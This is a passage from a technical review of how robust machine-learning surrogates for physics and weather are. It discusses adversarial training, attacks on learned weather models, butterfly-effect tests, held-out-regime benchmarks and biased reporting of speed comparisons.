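| Chosen by attacks | With denoiser | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The data chosen by attacks come from a procedure called active learning. It first trains a surrogate on 50 smooth waves. An attack then finds bumps that cause large errors, the solver computes the correct answers for new examples near those bumps, and training resumes with 20 more examples. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Between 30 and 70% of each new batch must be smooth waves, and the share rises if the clean error gets worse.

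Three of the four alternatives to standard training lower both the clean error and the error under attack. The fourth, training on random bumps, greatly reduces the error under attack but raises the clean error from 3.27% to 3.97%. Across the five strategies, those with lower clean error mostly have lower error under attack, but the two errors do not fall in proportion. The denoiser alone reduces the clean error by a fifth and the error under attack by nearly four-fifths, so better accuracy on clean data cannot account for most of the gain in robustness.

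The denoiser is a small network placed in front of the surrogate. It compresses the 64 initial velocities to 32 numbers, expands them to 64 again, and blends the result with the original:

new input = w × reconstructed input + (1 − w) × original input

Training sets the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. The researchers say the denoiser helps because its compression filters out the perturbation, but that does not fit their own measure of error. In the Burgers problem, a bump is a real feature of the initial flow, and the solver's answer includes its effects. If viscosity alone spread the bump out, it would still have about three-quarters of its height at the time of the prediction. If the denoiser removed the bump, the surrogate would miss its effects and the error would be large. An error of 2.64% under attack suggests that most of the bump gets through, so the denoiser probably helps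 in another way, perhaps by making the surrogate respond more smoothly to its inputs.

The last row of the table also needs caution because it reports an error of 0.83% under attack and 1.21% without one. The search can choose a bump of zero height, so on the same test cases the worst error cannot be lower than the clean error. Either the search missed worse inputs or the two averages cover different cases. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. Each result comes from a single training run, and the attacks used to choose training data were of the same kind as those used in the final test.

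Sun's Burgers experiments include more attacks and a separate set of shifted inputs. The shifted inputs replace the usual random initial velocities with other patterns, while the equation and boundary conditions stay the same. Sun took one trained surrogate and trained it further on either randomly perturbed inputs or inputs found by attacks. The table gives mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁶. For attacked inputs, it gives the highest average error among seven kinds of attack.

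| Further training | Familiar inputs, clean | Familiar inputs, attacked | Shifted inputs, clean | Shifted inputs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.4 | 272.7 | 894 | 1,458 |
| Random changes, solver answers | 0.6 | 6.8 | 398 | 770 |
| Attacks on L1 | 1.1 | 20.6 | 506 | 873 |
| Attacks on L2 | 3.4 | 30.4 | 554 | 935 |
| Attacks on L3, without the solver's derivative | 2.6 | 28.7 | 463 | 788 |
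| Attacks on L3, with the solver's derivative | 6.5 | 13.8 | 138 | 272 |

Every form of further training reduced all four errors, so accuracy and robustness both improved over the original surrogate. Part of this improvement is unrelated to attacks, because the original surrogate received neither the additional training nor the additional examples. Training on randomly changed inputs with solver answers is a better comparison, and it gave the lowest errors on familiar inputs, both clean and attacked.

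The ranking is very different on shifted inputs. Of the five retrained surrogates, the one trained on L3 attacks with the solver's derivative had the highest clean error on familiar inputs but the lowest on shifted ones, where its squared error of 138 was about a third of the next best result. Anyone choosing among the five by error on familiar inputs would pick the one trained on random changes, whose squared error on shifted inputs was 2.9 times the lowest.

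As with the image classifiers under shift, the most accurate model does not have the smallest degradation factor. On familiar inputs, attacks multiply the squared error of the surrogate trained on random changes by more than ten, but the original surrogate's by only 2.7.

On Darcy flow, training on L3 attacks had a clearer trade-off. The clean squared error on familiar inputs was 0.64, in units of 10⁻⁷, slightly higher than the original surrogate's 0.63, while the other training methods reduced it to between 0.23 and 0.31. The L3-trained surrogate had the lowest squared error under the strongest attack, 2.7 compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for the other retrained surrogates, and the lowest error on shifted inputs. It had no such advantage under weaker attacks. Under an attack on L1, its squared error was 1.2, compared with 0.84 for the original surrogate and less than 0.35 for the other retrained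 ones.

Sun attributes the poor fit on familiar Darcy inputs to training only on attacked examples. The active-learning procedure avoided this by always including smooth waves, which may be one reason its clean error fell. Since the two studies also differ in their equations, surrogates and attacks, they do not show how many clean examples are needed to prevent the poor fit.

The time needed to run the solver and compute its derivatives also limits this method. For Navier–Stokes flow, Sun completed only six rounds of training on L3 attacks. The average error was then lower on 1,015 of 1,442 shifted datasets. Sun estimates that 500 passes through the 1,150 training examples would take 446 days on one graphics processor.

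## Deliberately perturbed inputs to weather models

Three research teams have made limited changes to the starting data of learned weather models and obtained false forecasts of storms, heat and cyclone tracks. Small differences also grow in the real atmosphere, and none of the teams ran the altered data through a physics-based model, so it is unclear how much of the change in each forecast was model error.

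### How a forecast moves forward, and how differences grow

A learned weather model describes the atmosphere by values of temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at points on a global grid. The network predicts the state a fixed time ahead, often 6 to 24 hours, from the current state and, in some models, the previous one. The program feeds each prediction back in to get the next one until it reaches the required day. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a gridded record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

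Satellites, balloons and ground stations do not measure the weather exactly at the grid points, so forecasters have to estimate the starting state. In a process called data assimilation, they adjust a short forecast made from earlier data to fit the new readings, but the resulting estimate always contains some error.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how such errors grow. Errors the size of those in today's starting states double in about a day, measured by the kinetic energy of the wind differences. Much smaller errors grow far faster at first, mainly in thunderstorms and heavy rain, and then spread to larger scales. After about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns.

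Selz and Craig measured this growth with ICON, a physics-based weather model. They started several runs from conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. On a 2.5-kilometre grid, the energy of these differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Energy depends on the square of speed, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold, to roughly a third of today's starting uncertainty.

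A large change in a forecast can therefore be the correct response to a tiny change in the starting state. In Sun's terms, a study that reports only how far the forecast moved measures L1. Measuring L3, the model's own error, requires a physics-based run from the same altered state.

### False extremes in GenCast

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model that forecasts in 12-hour steps from two successive weather states. At each step, the network gradually turns random noise into a weather state, so repeated runs give an ensemble forecast. The researchers used the median of five runs.

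They drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and paired each with a random time in 2022. For each pair, they searched for changes to the starting data that would make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain two days later. They counted a value as extreme if it differed from the seasonal normal by more than 99% of yearly maxima do. They averaged this threshold over the globe and applied the average everywhere.

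The perturbation budget limited the noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the usual difference between a short forecast and the assimilated state. Imgrund and colleagues consider this a cautious estimate of what an attacker could do with one of the roughly 100 satellites that supply data. They describe the attack in their abstract as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. However, the budget limits the size of the changes, not their number, and the attack can alter values all over the globe.

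| Forecast quantity | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average increase at the largest budget | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | less than 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The wind increase is a 12-hour average, yet it is similar to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. The last column shows how often a statistical test would detect the noise needed to produce a false extreme, even if forecasters knew the normal noise level exactly.

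Two existing attack methods, designed for other networks of this type, did not reach the wind or rain threshold even with the largest budget. Testing GenCast with only those methods would have made it seem much more robust.

The researchers also hid three real events from forecasts made two and a half days ahead. They moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans and removed Cyclone Amphan's predicted rain from the target region. When they suppressed the 2006 European heat wave, GenCast forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which they call unnaturally mild.

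These results describe how GenCast responds to an altered grid, not how a whole forecasting system would respond. A real attacker could alter only the observations, which then pass through data assimilation. The attacker would also need the model's weights and would have to keep altering the observations as forecasters issued new forecasts.

### Temperature fields and cyclone tracks

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, another learned model, with a method they call WAAPO. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours. When they could change all 20 variables, the forecast temperatures were closer to this false target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours. Changing only the temperature near the ground gave similar results.

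The attack was less successful when Arif and colleagues confined the changes to a patch over South America. The forecast changed there, but its temperatures did not match the target. They suggest that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between regions. They present most of their results as maps of individual examples, without success rates.

They also compare their perturbations with random noise that has little effect on FourCastNet's average forecast. The total size of the perturbation was 0.565 times that of the noise when they changed near-ground temperature everywhere, and 0.105 times when they changed it only in the patch. But the noise covers all 20 variables over the whole globe, while each perturbation changes only one variable. Among the values that could be altered, the typical change works out at 0.76 units for the global perturbation and 0.59 for the patch,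 or about 2.5 and 2 times the 0.3 units for the noise.

The evidence that FourCastNet tolerates the noise is also limited, because it concerns the average of many forecasts. Random effects partly cancel in an average, so individual forecasts may have changed more than the average did.

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes Cyc-Attack, a method intended to redirect tropical cyclones in forecasts by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. A separate program, TempestExtremes, uses fixed rules to find cyclones in the forecast and join their positions into tracks. Cyc-Attack can alter the finished forecast before TempestExtremes processes it, but it tests GraphCast only when it alters the two starting states that GraphCast receives.

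Altering the finished forecast produced 56% of the target tracks in three-day forecasts from a set of 285 cyclones, and 75% in nine-and-a-half-day forecasts for ten major cyclones. Altering the starting states for those ten produced 65% of the target tracks, but 24% of the tracks in the resulting forecasts were false alarms. For the ten major cyclones, a target track counted as produced if at least half of its positions were within 2 degrees (about 220 kilometres) of the forecast track.

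Attacks on the starting states often failed when the target was far from the original track. For Hurricane Zeta, the researchers tried four targets at different average distances from that track.

| Average distance from the original track | Result |
|---|---|
| 755 km | Original track removed, but no cyclone on the target track |
| 480 km | Cyclone followed only the first part of the target track |
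| 240 km | Target reached |
| 180 km | Target reached |

Deng and colleagues suggest that two starting states give too little control over the 38 forecast steps that follow. They could produce a wider range of tracks by editing the finished forecast, because GraphCast did not have to generate the edited version.

Deng and colleagues also used a far larger perturbation budget than the one for GenCast, allowing any attacked value to change by up to three standard deviations. Some altered inputs fell outside the range of the comparison data. The height at which pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level, reached about 6,460 metres in the altered inputs, compared with a maximum of about 6,030 metres in the data. They call this excess slight and say a smaller budget could probably avoid it. Still, part of the forecast change may come from this distribution shift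 rather than from GraphCast's sensitivity to realistic inputs.

A detector trained on normal data flagged three of the ten altered inputs at a threshold that 5% of normal inputs exceed. After the researchers adjusted the detector with examples of their own attack, it flagged eight. At a stricter threshold, which 1% of normal inputs exceed, neither version flagged any.

### What a physics-based run would settle

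Imgrund and colleagues mention physics-based models only as a possible safeguard that forecasters could use to check any forecast of extreme weather. They note that a disagreement would not prove the learned model wrong, since learned models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately. The check would also miss a hidden storm, because forecasters would run it only when extreme weather was forecast. Arif and colleagues compare their altered forecasts with the target and the true weather, and Deng and colleagues compare theirs with the target tracks.

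The missing run matters less for security, because a false forecast is harmful even if the model responded correctly to the false data, as with a corrupted sensor in the heat exchanger. The GenCast results are good evidence of this danger, at least when an attacker can alter the assimilated state.

Physics-based weather models also respond strongly to certain changes in their inputs, so such responses in learned models are not evidence that learned models are easier to mislead. As Hakim and Agrawal explain in *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), meteorologists have long used adjoint models to find these changes. An adjoint model works backwards from a forecast to show which changes to the starting state would affect it most. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also deliberately includes fast-growing perturbations in its ensemble forecasts.

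The cold North Sea forecast is the most suspicious result because it suggests the attack pushed GenCast outside the range of realistic weather. But without a physics-based run, nobody can say how much of the heat should have remained.

A fair test would run the physics-based model from both the original and the altered state, and compare the change in its forecast with the change in GenCast's. Comparing changes removes much of the ordinary disagreement between the two models. The test would need several runs from each state because of chaos. It looks feasible, since an ensemble experiment with ICON on a 20-kilometre grid took 2,900 processor-core hours in an earlier study by Selz and Craig (2023), compared with 1.3 million on a 2.5-kilometre grid.

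### The same search as a source of plausible storms

Hakim and Agrawal use the same kind of search to look for gray swans, which are plausible extreme events that have not yet happened, so they want a small change in the input to produce a large response. Emergency planners and insurers can use such events to prepare for hazards missing from the short observational record.

Their model, NeuralGCM, solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. The search found a nearby starting state from which the storm turned west towards the US coast within two days, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The same search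 produced similar storms from four other hurricanes, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

To check the Fiona result, Hakim and Agrawal first ran the altered state through two higher-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, which have separately trained networks. The storm appeared within one grid cell of the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. This agreement makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one network, but all three versions have the same basic design and kind of training data.

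In the forecast, the storm formed when the hurricane merged with a trough, a southward dip of cold air in the jet stream, which is also how Sandy-like storms develop. Changing only the hurricane's surroundings still produced a 954 hPa storm, while changing only the hurricane mainly delayed its movement north. The trough reached −22 °C at the 500 hPa level, slightly colder than the lowest balloon reading for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, since 1963, which was −21 °C.

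Finally, they tried 1,000 random temperature perturbations of about the same average size. None produced a storm of similar strength in a similar position. This suggests that the event is very unlikely, but it is not evidence that the forecast is right, because random perturbations would also fail to reproduce a response that existed only in the model.

The search grid has a spacing of 2.8 degrees, about 300 kilometres, which is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona had a pressure of about 930 to 935 hPa during these two days, while the pressure in the unaltered forecast never fell below 976 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal say that a high-resolution traditional model still has to confirm their storms. Their checks go further than those in the three attack studies, but none of the four studies includes the decisive comparison with such a model.

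### Too little response to random differences

Selz (2023) compared ICON with Pangu-Weather, a learned model, using two sets of random perturbations. The first set matched today's uncertainty about the starting state. After three days, the differences between runs had 1.9 times as much energy in ICON as in Pangu-Weather, but their geographical patterns were fairly similar in the two models.

The perturbations in the second set were a thousand times smaller. In ICON the differences grew extremely fast during the first hours. In Pangu-Weather they grew about as slowly as the large ones had, and their energy only tripled in three days. That energy ended up about 100,000 times too small, so the wind differences were about 300 times too small. Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny differences that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Someone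 relying on its results would wrongly conclude that better observations could extend forecasts without limit.

Selz and Craig later repeated the test with six learned models, including GenCast, GraphCast and a later version of FourCastNet. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences between forecasts did not grow rapidly at first. In others, including the three just named, early growth was faster, but it came from numerical noise in the computation. Those differences were spread fairly evenly over the map, whereas in ICON they were concentrated in areas of rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the same model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

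After about two days, differences grew at similar rates in all the models, including ICON, so the learned models do reproduce the slower growth that dominates ordinary forecasts. Both studies used a single starting date, although the weather that day included many different conditions around the globe.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and training objective but gave them different amounts of detail.

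Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on every variable at every time step of the solver, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the solver, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small motions without the rapid error growth they cause. They also caution that a learned model that disagrees with a numerical one is not necessarily wrong.

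### Weak and strong responses in the same model

A model can respond weakly to random noise and strongly to chosen noise because the two test different things. Suppose that a weather state can change in a million independent directions. In a learned model, differences in one direction grow 100-fold over two days, while those in every other direction shrink by half. A random perturbation is spread over all the directions, so its squared size changes by the average of the squared factors:

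(1 × 100² + 999,999 × 0.5²) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.26

The random perturbation shrinks to about half its original size, since √0.26 ≈ 0.51. A perturbation chosen to lie entirely in the one growing direction becomes 100 times as large.

Suppose that in the real atmosphere differences grow 100-fold in 100,000 of the directions and shrink by half in the rest. The squared growth factor then averages about 1,000, so a random perturbation grows about 32-fold, while the strongest possible growth is still 100-fold. The learned model misses nearly all the growth of random differences. Its strongest response may still be exactly right, or it may be entirely wrong if real differences shrink in the model's one growing direction. Random perturbations cannot distinguish these cases, so the butterfly studies do not show whether the responses found by attacks are errors.

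The number of inputs also means that perturbations within the GenCast budgets could have a larger effect than their size suggests. GenCast receives two states of more than five million values each. In the linear classifier example, choosing a perturbation deliberately instead of at random multiplied its effect by the square root of the number of inputs, or about 3,200 for ten million inputs. By that rule, a chosen perturbation of 0.08% of the background error would have the same effect as random errors 2.5 times as large as the background error.

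This is only a rough guide, because it assumes a linear response, independent errors, and a perturbation that is 0.08% of the background error. Imgrund and colleagues describe their limit as an increase in noise, which could instead mean that total noise rises by 0.08%. Because the squares of independent errors add, the perturbation would then be about 4% of the background error, and GenCast would be less sensitive than the 0.08% figure implies.

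### Why skill scores register neither problem

Forecast skill scores compare the weather that followed with forecasts that started from ordinary estimates of the atmosphere. Those estimates already contain errors about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the butterfly tests. According to Selz, the rapid growth of small errors would dominate on average only if starting errors fell to 10 to 20% of their present level. In the 2023 study, the typical error of the three-day wind forecasts was between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second in every experiment, with Pangu-Weather slightly more accurate, even though tiny perturbations grew very differently.

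Skill scores, like other test averages, do not cover deliberately chosen perturbations, because ordinary errors in the starting conditions almost never match the pattern that a search finds.

Higher forecast skill can even accompany less realistic growth of small initial differences. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with different time steps, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one separately. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, tiny differences grew almost as they do in ICON, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

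Part of that loss may come from running the 1-hour network 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. The rapid growth of small differences in this network was also not fully realistic, because the largest early differences did not always occur where it rained, and differences at the smallest scales eventually became larger than is physically possible. Even so, anyone choosing among the four networks by forecast skill would pick the 24-hour one, even though tiny errors grow far too slowly in it.

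## Benchmarks that hold out whole physical regimes

Some benchmarks exclude a whole range of conditions from training, such as the highest flow speeds or every compound that contains a certain element. Researchers train a surrogate on the remaining data, then compare its error on new cases from the training range with its error in the excluded range. In recent tests, the difference has ranged from a slight decrease in error to a 35-fold increase.

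### What this kind of split can reveal

Suppose the pressure in a channel equals the square of the flow speed u, but a surrogate trained on speeds between 4 and 5 metres per second has learned the straight line 9u − 20.125. Within the training range, the line is off by at most 0.125, which is less than 1% of the true value. A random split of data from that range would therefore give an error below 1%, regardless of the number of test runs. At 6 metres per second the prediction is 6% too low, and at 8 it is 19% too low. Tests between 5 and 6 metres per second would expose the fault because they check whether the learned rule holds outside the training range.

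These tests would not reveal the 19% error at 8 metres per second, and in general they do not find the worst case. They give an average over an excluded range that researchers choose before they know where the model fails, and they usually vary one or two parameters that experts consider important. A search can combine many small changes that no expert would think of, such as a kink in the heat exchanger's otherwise smooth wall heating.

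Holding out a regime also tests a training method more than a finished surrogate. An engineer who has data for the excluded range would normally add them to the training set before using the surrogate, which would change the range that the training data cover.

### Five physics foundation models

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five designs for physics foundation models (DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon), which are networks meant for reuse across many kinds of physics. They tested four versions of each design, one trained from scratch and three of increasing size pretrained on other simulations. The eight test systems include waves, chemical reactions and swirling flows. Each model receives five frames of a simulation and predicts the next ten.

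The 25 test regimes form a grid, with five levels of complexity in the starting state and five time gaps between frames. Training covers only three of them: simple states with short gaps, medium states with medium gaps, and complex states with long gaps. The lowest and highest levels on each scale never occur in training. The table gives the results when training data are spread evenly over the three training regimes. The growth factor is a model's error divided by the same model's error on the same equation in the training regimes.

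| Test conditions | Regimes | Average relative L2 error | Average growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 3 | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar levels | 6 | 0.282 | 2.57 |
| Unfamiliar complexity | 6 | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Unfamiliar time gap | 6 | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both unfamiliar | 4 | 0.419 | 4.75 |

With an unfamiliar time gap, the average error is 1.9 times as large as in the familiar regimes, but the average growth factor is 4.75. The growth factor is higher because equations that the models predict almost perfectly in the familiar regimes dominate its average. For example, if a model's error rises from 0.01 to 0.09 on one equation and from 0.40 to 0.50 on another, the growth factors are 9 and 1.25, with an average of about 5. The average error rises only from 0.205 to 0.295, a factor of 1.4. The median growth factor, which is less affected by such equations,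 is 1.9 for unfamiliar time gaps and 1.3 for unfamiliar complexity.

On the wave equation, errors grow about ninefold when the time gap is longer than in training, and also when it is shorter. A shorter gap leaves less change to predict, so a model that had learned how waves move should predict it more accurately. The models seem to have learned only how far a wave travels in the gaps they were trained on.

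These shifts are fairly mild physically. In seven of the eight systems, the equations and their coefficients are the same in every regime, and only the starting state and the time gap change. In the eighth, a stirred flow, the complexity setting also changes the scale of the stirring. The benchmark therefore does not show how a model would perform with a new viscosity or geometry.

Chu and colleagues mainly measure the size of the drop and do not test whether the models keep their ranking under shift. DPOT has the lowest first-frame error in the familiar regimes, 0.019, and the largest average growth factor, 8.66. As with Shikhman's degradation factor, a large growth factor does not by itself mean a large error under shift. Comparing model sizes gives some indirect evidence about ranking. When the time gap is unfamiliar, the average growth factor is 3.2 for models trained from scratch, 4.2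 for small pretrained models and 6.3 for large ones. Yet when errors are averaged over all 25 regimes, 22 of which are absent from training, the large version has the lowest error of the three pretrained sizes in 23 of 40 pairings of design and equation. Larger models are thus often more accurate under shift too, but the gain from size is greater in familiar conditions.

The only correlation the study reports is between error on the first frame and average error over ten frames. The rank correlation is 0.86 across 160 pairings of model and equation, measured in familiar regimes. Because the pairings mix easy equations with hard ones, part of the correlation reflects differences between the equations.

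Errors within the familiar regimes also vary widely around the average of 0.225. The median error is 0.011 on a model of population spread, but the medium-sized MORPH has an error of 1.33 on the wave equation. Predicting zero everywhere would do better, with a relative error of exactly 1. The hardest system is usually the stirred flow for DPOT and GPhyT and the wave equation for MORPH and MPP, so someone who simulates waves could choose the wrong model by relying on the overall average.

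Training on a mixture that favours complex cases instead of simple ones lowered the familiar error by 7% and the error with unfamiliar time gaps by 3%. The average growth factor rose from 4.3 to 5.0 because the familiar error fell further. Pretraining was less reliable, increasing the error in 15 of 40 comparisons between medium-sized models. For Poseidon, it lowered the error on a decaying flow by 38% but nearly tripled the error on population spread.

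### Industrial simulations

The four tasks of Setinek and colleagues are closer to engineering practice. They cover rolling hot metal slabs, bending metal sheets, stress in a spinning motor rotor, and the flow of air and heat around a heat sink. The table gives the unadapted models' average normalised errors in the familiar and new regions of each task's main parameter, for the medium shift. For the last three tasks, the values are calculated from the errors after adaptation and the published improvements.

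| Task | Model | Error, familiar region | Error, new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | GraphSAGE | 0.025 | 0.262 |
| | Transolver | 0.027 | 0.940 |
| | PointNet | 0.035 | 0.305 |
| Sheet forming | Transolver | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| | GraphSAGE | 0.079 | 0.181 |
| | PointNet | 0.104 | 0.152 |
| Electric motor | Transolver | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| | PointNet | 0.188 | 0.266 |
| | GraphSAGE | 0.234 | 0.308 |
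| Heat sink | Transolver | 0.225 | 0.560 |
| | UPT | 0.246 | 0.556 |
| | GINO | 0.318 | 0.564 |
| | PointNet | 0.428 | 0.490 |

These figures allow a small comparison of rankings, although the study was designed to measure the drop and test remedies. The model with the lowest error in the familiar region also has the lowest error in the new region on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the heat sink, PointNet moves from last place to first, and the other three models have almost equal errors. The hot-rolling results show most clearly the risk of choosing between models with nearly equal scores. GraphSAGE and Transolver differ by 0.002 in the familiar region, but Transolver's error is more than three times as large in the new region. Three or four models per task are too few to fit a trend like those for image classifiers.

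The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the task. Transolver loses almost no accuracy on sheet forming and the motor, but its error grows 35-fold on hot rolling. This broadly matches how distinguishable the solver's outputs are in the two regions, measured at 1.77 for hot rolling and the heat sink, 0.93 for sheet forming and 0.31 for the motor.

### Whether adaptation recovers the loss

Engineers often know which new designs they want to simulate before they have run the solver on them. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to use this knowledge. It trains on solved cases from the familiar region together with unsolved inputs from the new one. Part of the network turns the input parameters into an internal code, and training minimises

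prediction error on solved cases + λ × distance between the codes of the two regions

The second term pushes the network to represent familiar and new inputs similarly, so that what it learned about the familiar inputs may also apply to the new ones. If λ is too large, the network may discard differences that matter physically.

Somebody has to choose λ without knowing any correct answers in the new region. One simple rule takes the model with the lowest familiar error. Two others reweight the familiar test cases so that they resemble the new region, using the identity

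average error in new region = average over familiar region of w(x) × error(x)

where w(x) is the density of input x in the new region divided by its density in the familiar one. The identity requires every new input to have some chance of occurring in the familiar region. In this benchmark the two regions do not overlap, so the condition fails for the raw inputs, just as the reweighting bound for the heat exchanger fails above 5.0 metres per second. The methods can still work in practice, but the identity does not guarantee it.

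Setinek and colleagues tried four adaptation methods with these three selection rules. For every model and task, the best combination lowered the overall error in the new region. On hot rolling, GraphSAGE's error fell from 0.262 to 0.199, which closes about a quarter of the gap to its error in the familiar region. However, they chose the best combinations by measuring error in the new region, which a user without correct answers there could not do.

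In the full hot-rolling results, 22 of the 36 combinations of model, adaptation method and selection rule gave a higher error in the new region than no adaptation. One of them raised GraphSAGE's error from 0.262 to 1.934. The same adaptation method gave 0.209 when λ was chosen using the correct answers, so nearly all of the increase came from a poor choice of λ.

The published gains from adaptation may also be too large. GraphSAGE's overall error in the new region fell by 24%, but its errors on the six reported physical fields, such as stress and temperature, fell by only 3 to 14%. In the familiar region, overall error fell by 20%, although no field improved by more than about 3%. An average of these fields cannot fall by a larger percentage than every field in it, so either the overall score includes something else or the scores with and without adaptation were calculated differently. If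 the field errors are right, adaptation reduced error by considerably less than the published 20% and 24%.

A lower overall error did not always mean a more useful prediction. In sheet forming, engineers care about the stress along a vertical line through the sheet. The best adaptation of Transolver lowered its overall error from 0.072 to 0.055 but raised its error along that line from 0.032 to 0.132.

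### Future climates and the problem of leakage

Climate emulators are surrogates for slow physics-based climate models, and they predict temperature and rainfall from emissions. They are meant for futures unlike the past, so testing them on conditions excluded from training resembles their intended use. But emulators often train on existing simulations of many possible futures. If the training set includes a high-emissions future, a test on high emissions does not test unfamiliar conditions. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model during training.

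In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent leakage by training three emulators only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. They tested the emulators on 2015 to 2023 and on two simulated futures up to 2100, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions. They compared the results with scores on a random tenth of the data for 1850 to 2014.

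Errors changed little in the new periods. For two convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, temperature errors fell by 1 to 5%, while rainfall errors rose by up to 7%. ClimaX, a larger pretrained model, had the lowest error in every test, but its errors rose for both temperature and rainfall, by up to 8.4% for rainfall under very high emissions. Agana Navarro and colleagues describe this as a tension between accuracy and stability, although the most accurate model on familiar data was also the most accurate on unfamiliar data. The study measures how much errors change, but three models are too few to establish a correlation between accuracy and robustness.

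The small changes are weak evidence of robustness because none of these emulators was accurate to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose. Their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. The researchers attribute the large errors partly to standard training settings and partly to the narrow range of past emissions. The attempt to prevent leakage was also incomplete, because ClimaX had been pretrained on historical simulations from the same family of climate models.

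### Materials with a missing element

In materials science, the excluded regime can be a chemical element. In *Evaluating the limits of the physics learned by a machine learning model*, Dale, Li and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which treat a material as atoms joined by links, on data from quantum-mechanical calculations. They left out every material containing one or more chosen elements, and the networks did not generalise to the excluded materials. The summary of their conference talk gives no error figures, so it does not show how badly the networks failed or whether more accurate models failed less.

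Dale and colleagues say the cause is unclear. It may be that some networks represent each element with its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. The numbers for an element absent from the training data would keep their random starting values, and nothing learned about its neighbours in the periodic table would carry over. If so, a random split could not reveal the problem, because nearly every element would appear in both the training and test sets.

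### Weak baselines and missing negative results

All of these conclusions rest on published scores, and there is good evidence that one kind, speed comparisons with conventional solvers on fluid-related equations, is too favourable to machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that make such comparisons. Of the 82 they found that were available by April 2023, 76 claimed to beat the solver.

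They judged each claim by two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. The solver must also be efficient for the problem. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 made a fair comparison.

The two researchers then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and in seven the solver beat the learned model. The most cited paper, which introduced the Fourier neural operator, had reported that its model was up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 × 64 grid. The model was 7 times faster than a different method on a 7 × 7 grid. The second most cited paper had reported a model 24 times faster than a solver, but the model was 10 times slower than the stronger solver.

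McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out negative results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They also examined 60 papers on a method that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers. Only 7 of these compared the method's speed with a solver's anywhere in the text. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage stated it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim consider this evidence of biased reporting, but not proof.

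Their counts concern speed, so they do not show that published errors are wrong or that surrogates are fragile. The counts also exclude weather models, seepage problems and several other subjects of robustness research. The findings still matter for robustness. If a surrogate is only seven times faster than a coarse solver, there is less reason to risk its failure in a new regime, where the solver would still be solving the right equations. Researchers who tend to omit unfavourable speed comparisons may also omit tests on conditions where their model does badly. Creators of robustness benchmarks can have the opposite incentive, since a benchmark that every model passes attracts less interest.

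A later review, *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), grades each claim in the Fourier neural operator paper separately, because one paper can offer strong evidence for one claim and "Red Flag" evidence for another. For instance, a low in-distribution error can be sound even if the speed comparison in the same paper is not. The review bases its grades on the paper's evidence and on independent tests of the same design, and does not repeat the experiments.

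### Claims of generalisation in machine maintenance

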